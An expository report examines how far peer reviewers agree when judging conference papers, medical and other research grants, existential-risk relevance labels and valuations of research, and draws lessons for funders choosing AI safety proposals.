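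Small differences in scale can still decide which proposals a fund supports. The score at which a paper had an even chance of acceptance differed by 0.8 points between the easiest and hardest topics, which is more than the 0.6-point gap between the two proposals in the example. If a few reviewers scored both kinds of proposal, the fund could link the scales, at least for research quality.

### Ethics flags

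Reviewers at NeurIPS 2021 could flag a paper for ethics specialists and name a concern such as privacy, discrimination or harmful applications. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, by Bengio, Raji and colleagues, reports that reviewers flagged 265 of the 9,122 submissions. Among the papers assigned to two committees, one committee flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were flagged by both.

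Assuming that all 882 duplicated papers count, the committees agreed on the 3 that both flagged and the 840 that neither did. Raw agreement is 843/882, or about 96%. But committees flagging papers at random at the same rates would have agreed on 95.03%, so

kappa = (0.9558 − 0.9503) / (1 − 0.9503) = 0.11

That is about a third of the kappa for acceptance. The committees agreed on flags more often than chance would predict, since if they had flagged at random, they would have both flagged three or more of the same papers only about 2% of the time. Still, when one committee flagged a paper, the other flagged it only 13% of the time.

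Reviewers on the same committee rarely agreed on which papers to flag either. Only 8 papers at the conference had flags from more than one reviewer. With four reviewers per paper, about 3 would have if the flags had been assigned at random.

A reviewer might have left the box empty after considering the possible harm and dismissing it, or without thinking about it at all. The second seems to have been common. Late in the process, the chairs searched the submissions for keywords and found papers that reviewers should have flagged but had not, including some that used retracted datasets and others on surveillance or generating faces and voices. The 96% may therefore include many papers whose ethics nobody considered.

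Agreement was much better among the specialists, who had to give an opinion. NeurIPS recruited 105 of them and assigned two to each flagged paper. Percentages from Bengio and colleagues imply that, where both responded, they agreed there was an issue in 39% of cases, agreed there was none in 35% and split in 26%, which gives a kappa of about 0.49. The specialists found it harder to agree on whether the authors had adequately acknowledged the problem, and split on about 35% of papers.

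The comparison with 0.11 isn't entirely fair. Flagged papers divide fairly evenly into those with and without an issue, which tends to raise kappa, and some flags were easy to dismiss because the reviewer had merely disliked the presentation. The specialists also joined the papers' discussions, so they may have influenced one another. But the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the difficulty is in noticing possible harm, rather than judging it once someone has raised it. A fund can address this by asking every reviewer how each proposal might increase risk, instead of providing an optional box.

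Existential harm would probably be harder to judge than most of the issues these specialists reviewed. They could often check whether a paper described how its authors obtained consent, or whether it used a retracted dataset, but there is no such check for whether a training method will bring dangerous AI systems forward by a year. The closest category, inappropriate applications and impact, was the most common reason for a flag in 2021, with 52 papers, but it also covered more immediate concerns such as human rights.

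Many flags are false alarms. NeurIPS (2022) found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of 419 flagged papers in its main track and in 50 of 81 in its datasets and benchmarks track. ACL's *2021Q3 Reports* (2021) reported 50 mistaken referrals out of about 247. Flags have remained rare, at 3.77% of NeurIPS submissions in 2023. A rule that let any single reviewer veto a project would therefore block a good deal of harmless work. At NeurIPS in 2021, requiring two reviewers to object would have stopped almost nothing.

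A correct flag can also be lost when the authors submit the paper elsewhere. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) found 446 later versions of papers that ICLR reviewers had flagged and that had been rejected or withdrawn. In 217 the authors had made no visible change in response to the concern, and in another 153 they had mainly changed the wording. Only 17% changed the methods or procedures in question. In the 25 review histories that Nishi and colleagues read closely, usually just one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so the next reviewers could easily miss it.

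They recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit. Safety funders could likewise tell one another why they rejected a project as dangerous, but then one reviewer's mistaken worry might lead other funders to reject a good project.

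## Reviewers of the same medical grant applications

Grant reviewers judge work that nobody has done yet, whereas conference reviewers can check a finished proof or experiment. A grant score is therefore partly a forecast of whether the method will work and whether the team can carry it out. Most decisions about funding AI safety research also involve such forecasts. The best-known experiment on agreement among grant reviewers comes from medicine, where a research group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had several panels review the same applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

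### Forty-three reviewers and 25 applications

Real NIH review meetings are confidential, so the group staged its own. It collected 25 cancer research applications, replaced the applicants' names with pseudonyms and recruited scientists who had recently won NIH grants of the same type. NIH had funded 16 of the applications at the first attempt and the other nine only after rejection and revision. For those nine, the reviewers saw the rejected versions.

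*'Your comments are meaner than your score'* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) describes the meetings. Each application went to two to four panels. In each panel, three assigned reviewers independently scored it from 1 (best) to 9 (worst) before the meeting. Most participants who answered a survey afterwards said the meeting was very similar or identical to a real one.

Before discussion, the reviewers hardly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.084, where 0 again means chance-level agreement. One application received an average score of 3.0 ("excellent") from one panel and 6.3 (slightly worse than "satisfactory") from another.

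*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) reports the better-known result, from an analysis of 43 reviewers' initial ratings and written critiques. The intraclass correlation of the ratings was 0 (95% interval 0 to 0.14), so two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for two different applications.

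### From criticisms to scores

Pier and colleagues counted the strengths and weaknesses in each critique and found that reviewers disagreed on these as well as on scores. Reviewers also differed in how they translated a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. Each reviewer was self-consistent, according to the university's account of the work by Hamilton (2018), *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*. But a list of weaknesses that led one reviewer to give a 3 could lead another to give a 5.

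In one recorded meeting, a panel member told a colleague that his summary sounded like a 5, although he had given the application a 4. He defended the 4 by listing the application's strengths, and said he would give it a 2 if the applicants fixed a particular weakness and resubmitted. She asked whether he meant the 4 to encourage them, and he said he did. NIH attaches an adjective to each number but leaves reviewers to decide what separates "outstanding" from "exceptional".

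Counting weaknesses gives a fatal flaw the same weight as a missing detail, so some of the inconsistency may be reasonable disagreement about how serious a problem is. The 2018 analysis also had only 83 ratings, about two per reviewer, which is too few to tell whether a reviewer is harsh in general or disliked a particular proposal.

A much larger dataset suggests that reviewers' general harshness explains little of their disagreement. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Adjusting every score for how lenient or strict the reviewer usually was reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. As at NeurIPS in 2014, most disagreement comes from how particular reviewers respond to particular proposals. Some of these responses may not be stable opinions. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*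 (2024) distinguishes agreement between reviewers from the consistency of one reviewer over time. Most research on grant review has neglected the latter.

The same thing could easily happen with AI safety proposals. Two reviewers might both write that an interpretability method has worked only on small models. One gives the proposal a 4 because the dangerous models will be large, and the other gives it an 8 because small models are the sensible place to start. If the fund records only the scores, it can't tell that the reviewers agree about the facts.

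### What a narrow range does to agreement

The main objection to the 2018 result is that the applications were too similar in quality. A narrow range of quality lowers the intraclass correlation, and Erosheva and colleagues argue that it can reduce the correlation to zero.

| Proposal | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Reviewer 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
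| Average | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The reviewers are two points apart on every proposal, which gives an error variance of 2. Errors also make the averages differ from one another, so an estimate of the real differences between proposals has to subtract that part:

variance between works = variance of the averages − error variance / number of reviewers

For all six proposals this is 5.6 − 2/2 = 4.6, and the intraclass correlation is 4.6 / (4.6 + 2), or 0.70. For A, B and C alone it is 1 − 2/2 = 0, so the intraclass correlation is also 0. Their averages differ no more than they would from errors alone. If the averages were any closer together, the result would be negative, and the usual methods would report it as zero.

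How much of the NIH result this can explain depends on how accurately NIH selects applications. Suppose NIH funds the top 18% according to the average of three ratings, each with a reliability of 0.34, the figure for the full range of its applications. Many applications would get into that group by luck, so it would keep about half of the full pool's variance in quality. A new reviewer's scores would then have a reliability of about 0.21 within the group. If NIH picked the best 18% without error, the reliability would be about 0.10.

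The interval of 0 to 0.14 includes the second value but not the first. Chance could account for the difference. With 25 applications and 83 ratings, a true reliability of 0.21 would produce an estimate of zero about one time in twenty, and a true reliability of 0.34 would do so less than one time in a hundred. A narrow range therefore makes the result much less surprising, though it may not fully explain it. The nine rejected versions should have widened the range somewhat, which weakens the objection.

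The pseudonyms may also be part of the explanation. NIH reviewers normally know who the applicants are and rate their qualifications. Hiding names probably lowers agreement, as Eric Price suggested about NeurIPS.

Evidence from Australia suggests that a moderately narrow range of proposal quality lowers agreement but doesn't eliminate it. The Australian Research Council screened out roughly the weakest fifth of proposals before sending the rest to reviewers, and the reliability of a single rating among the remaining 2,331 was 0.15 to 0.17. A narrow range also lowered the intraclass correlation at the Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders. Its reviewers differed least in their scores for the same application, but its correlation was the lowest of the four funders, at 0.18, because scores also differed least between applications.

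The objection is therefore a good reply to anyone who cites the 2018 paper as proof that grant review is completely arbitrary. It is less reassuring for a fund that can afford only a few of its strongest proposals. In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee accept that when some funders support fewer than 10% of applicants, it is important to know whether reviewers can tell the best proposals apart. They argue that scores given on a scale for all possible applications can't answer this question, and suggest rating the finalists as a separate task. A fund could do this by giving reviewers a new scale for the shortlist, on which the weakest finalist gets the lowest score.

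### Agreement at other funders

Journal reviewing is a useful comparison because it concerns finished work. The average reliability of 0.34 for journal reviewers comes from *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010), a meta-analysis covering 19,443 manuscripts. For grants, *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) analysed 23,414 ratings from the Austrian Science Fund, and *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* (Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding, 2017) examined the evidence on medical grant reviewing.

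| What reviewers judged | Number of works | Reliability of one rating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal manuscripts | 19,443 | 0.34 | Bornmann and colleagues |
| NIH applications, full range | 2,076 | 0.34 | Erosheva and colleagues |
| Austrian Science Fund proposals | 8,329 | 0.26 | Mutz and colleagues |
| Applications to four Norwegian funders | 24,690 | 0.18–0.29 | Hesselberg and colleagues |
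| Academy of Finland health applications | 65 | about 0.23 | Guthrie and colleagues |

Most of the grant figures are below the journal average, as expected if proposals are harder to judge. But the NIH figure equals it, and the funders differ in their scales and in how much their applicants vary, so the table is only weak evidence that the missing results explain the lower figures.

Some studies report much better agreement. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found that reviewers of these European research grants agreed closely, both in their independent assessments and after meeting. They suggest that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason. But they measured agreement by how far scores were from the average for the same proposal, and this measure shows close agreement whenever all reviewers score all proposals highly.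 The Foundation Dam's reviewers also did well on this measure.

Choosing reviewers with more expertise doesn't seem to increase agreement. Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted that specialists would agree more than general panel members, but the specialists disagreed about 15% more. Specialists may notice more of the issues on which informed people differ, or funders may send them the most difficult applications. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* (2016) reports that pairs of reviewers, whether their expertise was high or low, agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the weaker applications but only 33–35% of the top ones. Chance alone would make agreement lower on the top applications because there are few of them, as with acceptances at NeurIPS. Still, a fund shouldn't expect reviewers to agree about its best proposals just because they are specialists.

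### Discussion within and between panels

Panel meetings are supposed to correct mistakes by letting reviewers share what they know. In the Wisconsin experiment, the meetings produced agreement within each panel. Average alpha among the assigned reviewers rose from 0.090 to 0.553, and reached 0.665 after the rest of the panel voted. Part of that last increase occurred because NIH expects the other members to score within the range that the assigned reviewers announce.

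Agreement between panels did not improve. Two panels began with the same average score, 3.0, for one application. In one of them, all three reviewers had settled on a 4 when the chairperson remarked that the concerns they had discussed were serious for such a good score. All three then changed to a 5, which is a worse score. The other panel's reviewers kept their average of 3.0, and a third panel had scored the application too poorly to discuss it.

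Pier and colleagues conclude that discussion made the panels disagree more. Among the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the average gap between the highest and lowest panel grew from 0.71 points to 1.31. But panels discussed only the half of their applications with the best initial scores, so the 0.71 leaves out any panel that had scored the application badly. Including those panels' initial scores raises the gap before discussion to 1.31. This comparison is also imperfect, because adding panels tends to widen the gap, but much of the apparent growth could come from the selection. The experiment is therefore better evidence that discussion didn't reduce disagreement between panels than that it increased it.

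An experiment by Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) supports the more cautious conclusion. They randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels, which both reviewed the same 65 applications to the Academy of Finland. Panel discussion did not improve the reliability of the reviewers' independent evaluations. At NeurIPS in 2021, discussion also left the correlation between committees almost unchanged. Hesselberg and colleagues warn that agreement after a meeting can come from deference or anchoring on the first score, in which case the panel has become more confident without learning anything.

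### What is different about AI safety proposals

The Wisconsin panels needed 42 experienced reviewers from one branch of medicine. An AI safety fund would probably struggle to find that many qualified people who had no connection to the applicants. Pseudonyms would help less in AI safety, because specialists in a small field can often recognise a research agenda without seeing a name. Reviewers who know the applicants may agree more than the NIH reviewers did, partly because they share an opinion of those applicants. An intraclass correlation of 0.6 from such a fund would therefore be harder to interpret than 0.34 from NIH. The effect of a shared opinion also depends on how safety funders combine their advisers' scores.

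Medical funders can at least compare reviewers' scores with later results. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) describes an analysis of about 130,000 NIH grants, in which a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-up patents. A reanalysis found that the scores predicted results only at the very top and were almost useless between the best 2% and the best 20%, where NIH usually has to set its funding cutoff. Such findings have led some researchers to propose choosing among the good applications by lottery.

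Citations and patents are only proxies for health benefits, but when a medical grant leads to a treatment, a trial can show whether patients who receive it live longer than those who don't. A safety fund can find out whether AI companies adopted a method it paid for, and perhaps whether the method catches dangerous behaviour in tests, but it can't run a comparable trial to measure whether the method reduces existential risk.

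## Rating papers for relevance to existential risk

A paper can be relevant to existential risk without reducing it. For example, an essay arguing that AI will never threaten humanity is on topic even if it makes nobody safer. A technical paper can also make AI systems safer without mentioning catastrophe. Volunteers who labelled thousands of abstracts by topic for a Cambridge research centre often disagreed about which ones were relevant. Relevance should still be easier to judge than effect, because readers can usually tell a paper's topic from its abstract but have to predict its effect.

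### The TERRA bibliography

The volunteers were building The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA), a bibliography that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge maintains. *Accumulating Evidence Using Crowdsourcing and Machine Learning* (Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure and the results up to August 2018.

The team first searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for phrases such as "human extinction", "doomsday" and "global catastrophe". A website then showed each volunteer titles and abstracts from the results in random order. The volunteer marked each publication as relevant or irrelevant, and noted which risks it covered, such as AI or climate change. Anyone could take part. Of the 51 people who did, 19 labelled at least 500 publications each, and eight of those 19 worked at the centre.

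The written criteria required a relevant publication to be explicitly about the possibility, probability, impact or management of a global catastrophe. For example, they covered a paper on the probability of an asteroid impact that could kill everyone, but not one on the geological traces of a past impact. The team counted a risk as catastrophic if it would kill roughly 10 million people or more, so TERRA includes work on disasters that humanity would survive. Volunteers were supposed to skip papers whose relevance they were uncertain about, but include papers they were ambivalent about.

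People labelled 10,001 of the 12,635 publications in the database. At least two people labelled 5,961 of these, and their votes show how much they agreed.

| People who called the paper relevant | Papers |
|---|---|
| None | 4,239 |
| One | 1,094 |
| Two or more | 628 |

Shackelford and colleagues report 87% agreement across all 5,961 papers, but only 56% on the 1,722 that at least one person called relevant. They count an evenly split vote, such as two people disagreeing about a paper, as 50% agreement. Overall agreement was high mainly because most papers were easy to reject. The ethics flags at NeurIPS showed the same pattern, with high agreement on which papers not to flag and little on which to flag.

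TERRA has no published kappa, but the counts allow a rough estimate. If volunteers came across papers at random, with an average of 1.6 assessments per paper, 46% of the database would have had at least two assessors. The actual figure was 47%, so the assumption seems reasonable. Under this assumption, a kappa of about 0.3 reproduces the counts in the table if volunteers called about 16% of papers relevant on average. If they had labelled papers at random at that rate, only about 330 papers would have received two or more relevant votes, roughly half the actual number.

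Single volunteers judging relevance agreed about as well as whole NeurIPS committees judging quality, whose kappa was 0.33 in 2014, and the two people who chose papers for a literature review, whose kappa was 0.31. So relevance may be only slightly easier to judge than quality. The keyword search probably lowered the volunteers' kappa, because it had already removed nearly all the obviously irrelevant research. The instruction to skip uncertain cases should have raised it.

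Volunteers' agreement on papers about AI was significantly above the 56% average, and their agreement on papers about biotechnology was the highest, at 74%. Shackelford and colleagues suggest that some risks may be more central to how people define the field, and warn against neglecting the less distinctive ones. Some of the difference between topics could come from the method, since a paper that more people consider relevant has more chances to receive a topic label.

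TERRA's bibliography includes every paper that at least one person called relevant, and ranks papers by the number of relevant votes minus the number of irrelevant ones. A paper with one relevant vote and three irrelevant votes stays in the list with a score of −2. This rule suits someone reviewing the literature, who can quickly discard an irrelevant paper but may never find a missing one. A funder who wanted a shortlist might instead require two relevant votes, which would cut the list from 1,722 papers to 628.

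The team also trained a classifier, a neural network that predicts relevance from the first 200 words of an abstract. It learned from 80% of the labelled papers that had abstracts, and the team tested it on the rest. Shackelford and colleagues don't explain how they turned split votes into a single label for training. They set the classifier at three levels of strictness:

| Setting | Share of relevant papers it found | Share of its selections that were relevant |
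|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 96% | 24% |
| Medium | 75% | 33% |
| Strict | 50% | 50% |

Inconsistent labels may partly explain why these results look mediocre, since some of the classifier's apparent mistakes may be papers that a different volunteer would have labelled the other way. With a kappa of 0.3, when one volunteer calls a paper relevant, a second agrees only about 41% of the time. A human assessor tested against another's labels would therefore have found about 41% of the relevant papers, and about 41% of their selections would have been relevant. The classifier's strict setting did at least as well, although the comparison is inexact because some labels probably combined several people's votes.

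At the lenient setting, the classifier selected 1,258 of 2,758 unlabelled papers, so people could skip more than half of the reading and miss about 4% of the relevant papers. But the classifier was trained on people's judgments of which abstracts were relevant, and its training data didn't show whether any of the research had made a catastrophe less likely.

### Which papers count as safety research

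TERRA's volunteers at least shared one set of criteria. Projects that define the category differently can collect very different papers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared research on AI safety with research on AI ethics, which deals more with problems such as discrimination and unfair automated decisions. For ethics, it used all 1,770 papers from two conferences, AIES and FAccT.

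They could not do the same for safety, because it had no peer-reviewed conference of its own. They started with 383 papers from their own earlier review, then added 1,397 by searching the output of 35 laboratories and other organisations, along with that of some individual researchers. They left out papers that did not focus on AI safety or that were about a specific application, such as electrical grids. The safety collection had 1,780 papers, almost exactly as many as the ethics collection. With only the papers from the earlier review, safety would have looked about a fifth the size of ethics. A comparison of the two fields based on these totals would therefore mostly reflect how the collections were made.

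The rules also separate papers on the same subject. Both collections include work on jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards), interpretability and flawed benchmarks. A jailbreaking paper counts as ethics if it appeared at FAccT, but a similar one from a listed laboratory counts as safety.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh partly addressed this by classifying each paper twice, first with only its own field's categories and then with both fields' categories. The first classification shows what each field works on, and the second reveals overlaps that the first would hide. One of the two researchers classified every paper, choosing up to three detailed categories from lists of 60 ethics risks and 56 safety risks, and did the same for ways of reducing those risks. He or she saw only titles and abstracts, in random order, with the categories shuffled each time. This limits bias from famous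 names and from the order of the lists, but agreement can't be measured with only one annotator. With so many categories, two people could easily recognise the same topic and classify it differently.

Most of the safety collection would probably fail TERRA's test, because it includes papers on overfitting, noisy labels and models that perform worse on unfamiliar data. Such work may help prevent a catastrophe, but few of these papers are explicitly about one. Silva's much narrower definition likewise excluded most of what Roytburg and Miller classed as safety research. Equally careful people could therefore give a funder estimates of how much existential-risk research exists that differ by a factor of several.

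### Relevance, methods and contribution

The Unjournal's evaluators give scores instead of yes-or-no labels. To score relevance to global priorities, they judge whether a paper's topic and approach could help people decide which problems and interventions to prioritize, which is still mostly a judgment about topic. A separate score for advancing knowledge and practice comes closer to measuring a paper's effect, because it covers how much the work contributes, particularly to high-impact interventions.

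Reinstein's 2025 analysis found more agreement about methods than about relevance, but later results make that difference look less certain. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) measures how similarly pairs of human evaluators ranked papers, using about 37 papers with at least two evaluations. Its online appendix, *Appendix A — Results*, gives Krippendorff's alpha for 33 papers.

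| Score | Alpha, 49 papers (Reinstein) | Rank correlation, about 37 papers (Klotzbücher and colleagues) | Alpha, 33 papers (*Appendix A*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Claims and evidence | not reported | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Relevance to global priorities | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| Advancing knowledge and practice | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Evaluators agreed more about methods than about relevance in the first two columns, but the reverse is true in the last column. The samples overlap, so this reversal comes largely from which papers each sample includes and how each analysis measures agreement. With 37 papers, the 95% interval is about −0.20 to 0.44 for a correlation of 0.13, and about 0.04 to 0.61 for a correlation of 0.36. The Unjournal's data therefore can't establish that relevance is harder to judge than methods.

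There are also two reasons to expect low agreement about relevance here even if evaluators judge it well. First, The Unjournal chooses papers partly for their relevance to global priorities, so their relevance probably varies less than their methods do. Second, evaluators score each paper against other recent work in the same area. One evaluator might compare a pandemic preparedness paper with all of health economics and give it a 95, while another compares it with other pandemic research and gives it a 50.

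Agreement about advancing knowledge and practice is low in all three columns. This may be because contribution is hard to predict, and it fits the 2014 NeurIPS result that committees agreed less about impact than about quality. However, the question combines contribution to a field with contribution to practice, so evaluators may only have differed in how they weighted the two.

Evaluators also seem to have trouble separating a paper's topic from its contribution. Reinstein found a correlation of 0.68 between individual evaluators' scores for relevance and for advancing knowledge, compared with 0.53 between their scores for methods and for advancing knowledge. The higher correlation may arise because work on important topics contributes more. But if evaluators give credit for the topic alone, a weak paper on human extinction could score higher for contribution than it deserves.

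Evaluators underestimate how uncertain these judgments are. Each evaluator gives a range that should have a 90% chance of containing the paper's true score. If the ranges were accurate and two evaluators' errors were independent and equally large, each range would contain the other evaluator's best estimate about 76% of the time. In Reinstein's data this happened 54% of the time for relevance, 56% for methods and 51% for advancing knowledge. A funder could ask reviewers for such ranges, but should treat them as too narrow.

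None of this evidence comes from machine learning papers. The Unjournal mostly evaluates economics and social science. An economist judging a development programme can often draw on trials of similar programmes, but reviewers of AI safety research have no record of prevented AI catastrophes to compare it with.

### Writing out how a paper reduces risk

Hendrycks and Mazeika designed a questionnaire, called an x-risk sheet, that authors complete for their own papers. It asks directly how the work makes advanced AI safer and whether it makes AI more capable in general. Seven of its 15 questions require written answers, and the other eight have boxes to tick.

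They filled in sheets for five papers as examples. One was *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which develops a method known as adversarial training. An attacker can make an image classifier fail by changing an image very slightly, so the method trains the classifier on the most damaging small changes it can find. TERRA's criteria would probably exclude the paper, since it is not explicitly about a global catastrophe. The main questions and answers, in condensed form, were:

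| Question | Answer for adversarial training |
|---|---|
| How does the work reduce existential risk? | An advanced AI may exploit flaws in the goal it was given, much as an attacker would, and this method could make goals harder to exploit |
| Which contributing factors does it affect indirectly? | Safety culture, the cost of safety features and the robustness of monitoring tools |
| What disaster could it prevent? | An AI with power over human lives meets its formal goal in a way that nobody wanted |
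| Do the results rest on fragile evidence? | No |
| Does the method depend heavily on reliable humans? | No |
| Does it conflict with capability or profit? | Yes |
| How does it improve safety more than capabilities? | It makes models less accurate on ordinary images and more expensive to train |
| How might it speed up capabilities? | Other research found that adversarial training can improve language models |
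| Does it advance ordinary capabilities research? | No |

Two careful people could fill in this sheet quite differently. The method reduces accuracy, which counts in its favour on one question because it means the method doesn't make AI more powerful. The same loss of accuracy counts against it on another question because it gives developers a reason not to use the method. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that most real-world image classifiers are trained without it, but expect that further research could reduce the loss of accuracy. A more sceptical reader might conclude that the method prevents very little because few developers adopt it.

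The tick boxes also require judgment. Adversarial training has improved language models, but Hendrycks and Mazeika left its capabilities boxes empty because the original paper did not include that improvement and there seemed to be little further gain available. They did the same for one of their own papers, which introduced text-based games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. While doing that research, they and their co-authors sped up text generation with the language model GPT-2. They write in the sheet that this contributed to capabilities research, but they left the box empty because other tools already offered similar speed. Another reader could reasonably have ticked a capabilities box in both cases.

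Authors might also judge their own work too generously. The sheet is meant to counter this by having them argue against their own work, and some of the example answers include such arguments. For example, according to the answer on adversarial training, the type of small change it defends against may be irrelevant to how AI systems exploit their goals. An outsider would not necessarily be more accurate, but large differences between their answers and the authors' would show which parts of the case needed checking.

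The broad definition of indirect effects leaves more room for disagreement. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue against demanding a direct link between each piece of research and a particular disaster, because accidents in complex systems usually have many causes. They therefore accept contributions to safety culture, standards and better monitoring. Their account of accidents is sensible, but researchers can claim that almost any competent safety paper improves safety culture, and the sheet provides no way to measure the improvement.

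There seems to be no published test of whether two people fill in the sheet the same way. One would be fairly easy to run, at least for the eight tick boxes, by giving several readers the same papers and calculating kappa for each box. But even perfect agreement on the boxes would not rank the papers, because the sheet has no overall score or rule for combining the answers. A fund choosing between interpretability and a capability evaluation could use the sheet to see what each proposal assumes, but not to tell which would reduce the risk more.

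No study seems to have had several raters score the same machine learning papers for existential-risk reduction. The closest evidence is probably a survey by O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in which 53 experts rated research areas rather than papers. Experts who agree that an area is promising can still disagree about whether a particular paper in it will help.

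## Estimating how much research works and AI safety grants are worth

The x-risk sheet helps authors describe how a paper might reduce risk, but not estimate by how much. Such estimates are rarely published. Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked whether anyone had published even a rough estimate of how much a $10 million donation to a particular AI safety charity would reduce the risk of extinction. Two small 2022 experiments by Nuño Sempere of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute show how much people disagree when they try to quantify the value of research.

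### Fifteen documents compared in pairs

In the first experiment, described in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) recruited six researchers from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, to compare 15 pieces of writing. He respected their judgment and expected them together to influence several million dollars of grants. Each spent one to two hours on the comparisons. The least ambitious piece was a comment on an internet forum, and the most famous was Claude Shannon's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding text of information theory. The others included Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, a paper on how a measure can stop being useful once people optimise for it.

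An app showed the researchers two documents at a time and asked how many times as valuable one was as the other. It chose the pairs by merge sort, a standard procedure that puts small groups of items in order and then merges the groups. With this method, one rater had to compare only 36 of the 105 possible pairs. Merge sort also stops a rater from ranking A above B, B above C and C above A, but it doesn't make the ratios consistent with each other.

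The six orderings were fairly similar, with a few exceptions. For example, Linch Zhang gave a high value to a forum question he had written, while Misha Yagudin thought it was worth little. Zhang rated another of his own posts lower than most of the other raters did, so he was not simply favouring his own work.

The raters disagreed much more about the size of the differences in value. Fin Moorhouse's answers put the best document 5.1 orders of magnitude above the worst, or about 130,000 times as valuable. For Gavin Leech, the gap was 12.6 orders of magnitude, or about 4 trillion times. The average gap was 7.6 orders of magnitude.

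In the comments on Sempere's post, one commenter defended gaps of this size by comparing *Superintelligence* with an unfinished wiki article on the same list. The commenter estimated that the book had 100,000 times as many readers, a subject over 1,000 times as important, and 1,000 times as many new ideas, and multiplied these to get a difference of 11 orders of magnitude. This counts some of the book's advantages twice if it had so many readers partly because its subject was important and its ideas were new. Another commenter cited an argument that many charities differ by a factor of 10 to 100 at most.

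Individual raters also contradicted themselves. Yagudin judged document M to be twice as valuable as L, L 100 times as valuable as K, and K twice as valuable as J. Multiplied together, these ratios make M 400 times as valuable as J, but when he compared the two directly, he answered 33. Leech tried hard to be consistent, and Sempere thought he mostly succeeded, but one of his ratios was 10 when calculated from one set of his comparisons and 50,000 from another.

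The trouble was partly that "value" had no fixed meaning. Sempere found that some participants were unsure what to estimate, so he decided to specify one of three definitions in future. Total value is all the good that came from a work. Counterfactual value is the difference it made compared with a world in which nobody wrote it. Shapley value divides the credit among everyone whose contribution was needed. Information theory may have enormous total value but much less counterfactual value if someone else would have invented it a few years later. Zhang said he had very little intuition for counterfactual value because it depends on specific events, such as whether a report changed one funder's mind.

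### Moss's model

Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, analysed the same answers with a statistical model that treats contradictions as random errors:

log(stated ratio of A to B) = log(value of A) − log(value of B) + error

Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so an answer ten times too high and one ten times too low count as equally large errors. Linear regression then finds the values that minimize the sum of squared errors across all of a rater's answers. A comment on *Relative value functions* (2023), a later post on the institute's approach, traces this method to a 1952 paper by the statistician Henry Scheffé.

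Yagudin's direct comparison implies that document M is worth 33 times as much as document J, while the other three answers together imply 400 times. Sempere combined such estimates by taking their geometric mean, which here is √(400 × 33), or about 115. Regression instead gives the direct comparison three times the weight, because the estimate of 400 depends on three answers, each with its own error. From these four answers alone, it would estimate that M is worth about 62 times as much as J.

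The typical size of the errors measures how inconsistent a rater is. For five of the six raters, the typical error was between 0.86 and 1.04 on the log scale, so a typical answer was off by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. With errors of that size, a contradiction as large as Yagudin's is unremarkable and should turn up in about 15% of such loops of four answers.

Leech's score was 2.22, or a factor of about 9, which made him the least consistent of the six even though Sempere had singled him out as consistent. A few extreme answers caused Leech's high score, which fell to 0.87, in line with the others, when Moss removed four of them. The regression also reduces the gap between Leech's best and worst documents from 12.6 orders of magnitude to about nine, so some of the original gap came from the way Sempere combined the answers.

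Moss advises raters not to aim for consistency. A rater who calculates each new answer from earlier ones will get a better score, but the new answer adds no information. Judging each pair afresh is more useful, and asking the same question twice, some time apart, may be too.

Moss measured agreement between raters with a version of Lin's concordance coefficient, which is 1 when raters give identical values and falls when their values differ in order, average level or spread. It was 0.70 across all six raters, and pairs ranged from 0.40 for Moorhouse and Leech to 0.91 for Leech and Yagudin. Moss was impressed, and 0.70 is about twice the usual reliability of a single peer reviewer.

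The comparison is misleading, though, because the list contained both a forum comment and the founding text of information theory, and a wide range of quality raises such coefficients. The values are also logarithms, so if the documents cover about seven orders of magnitude, two raters can agree at 0.70 and still typically differ by about a factor of ten on the same document. Nine AI safety grants that had already passed a foundation's review would probably vary less, so agreement about them would look worse.

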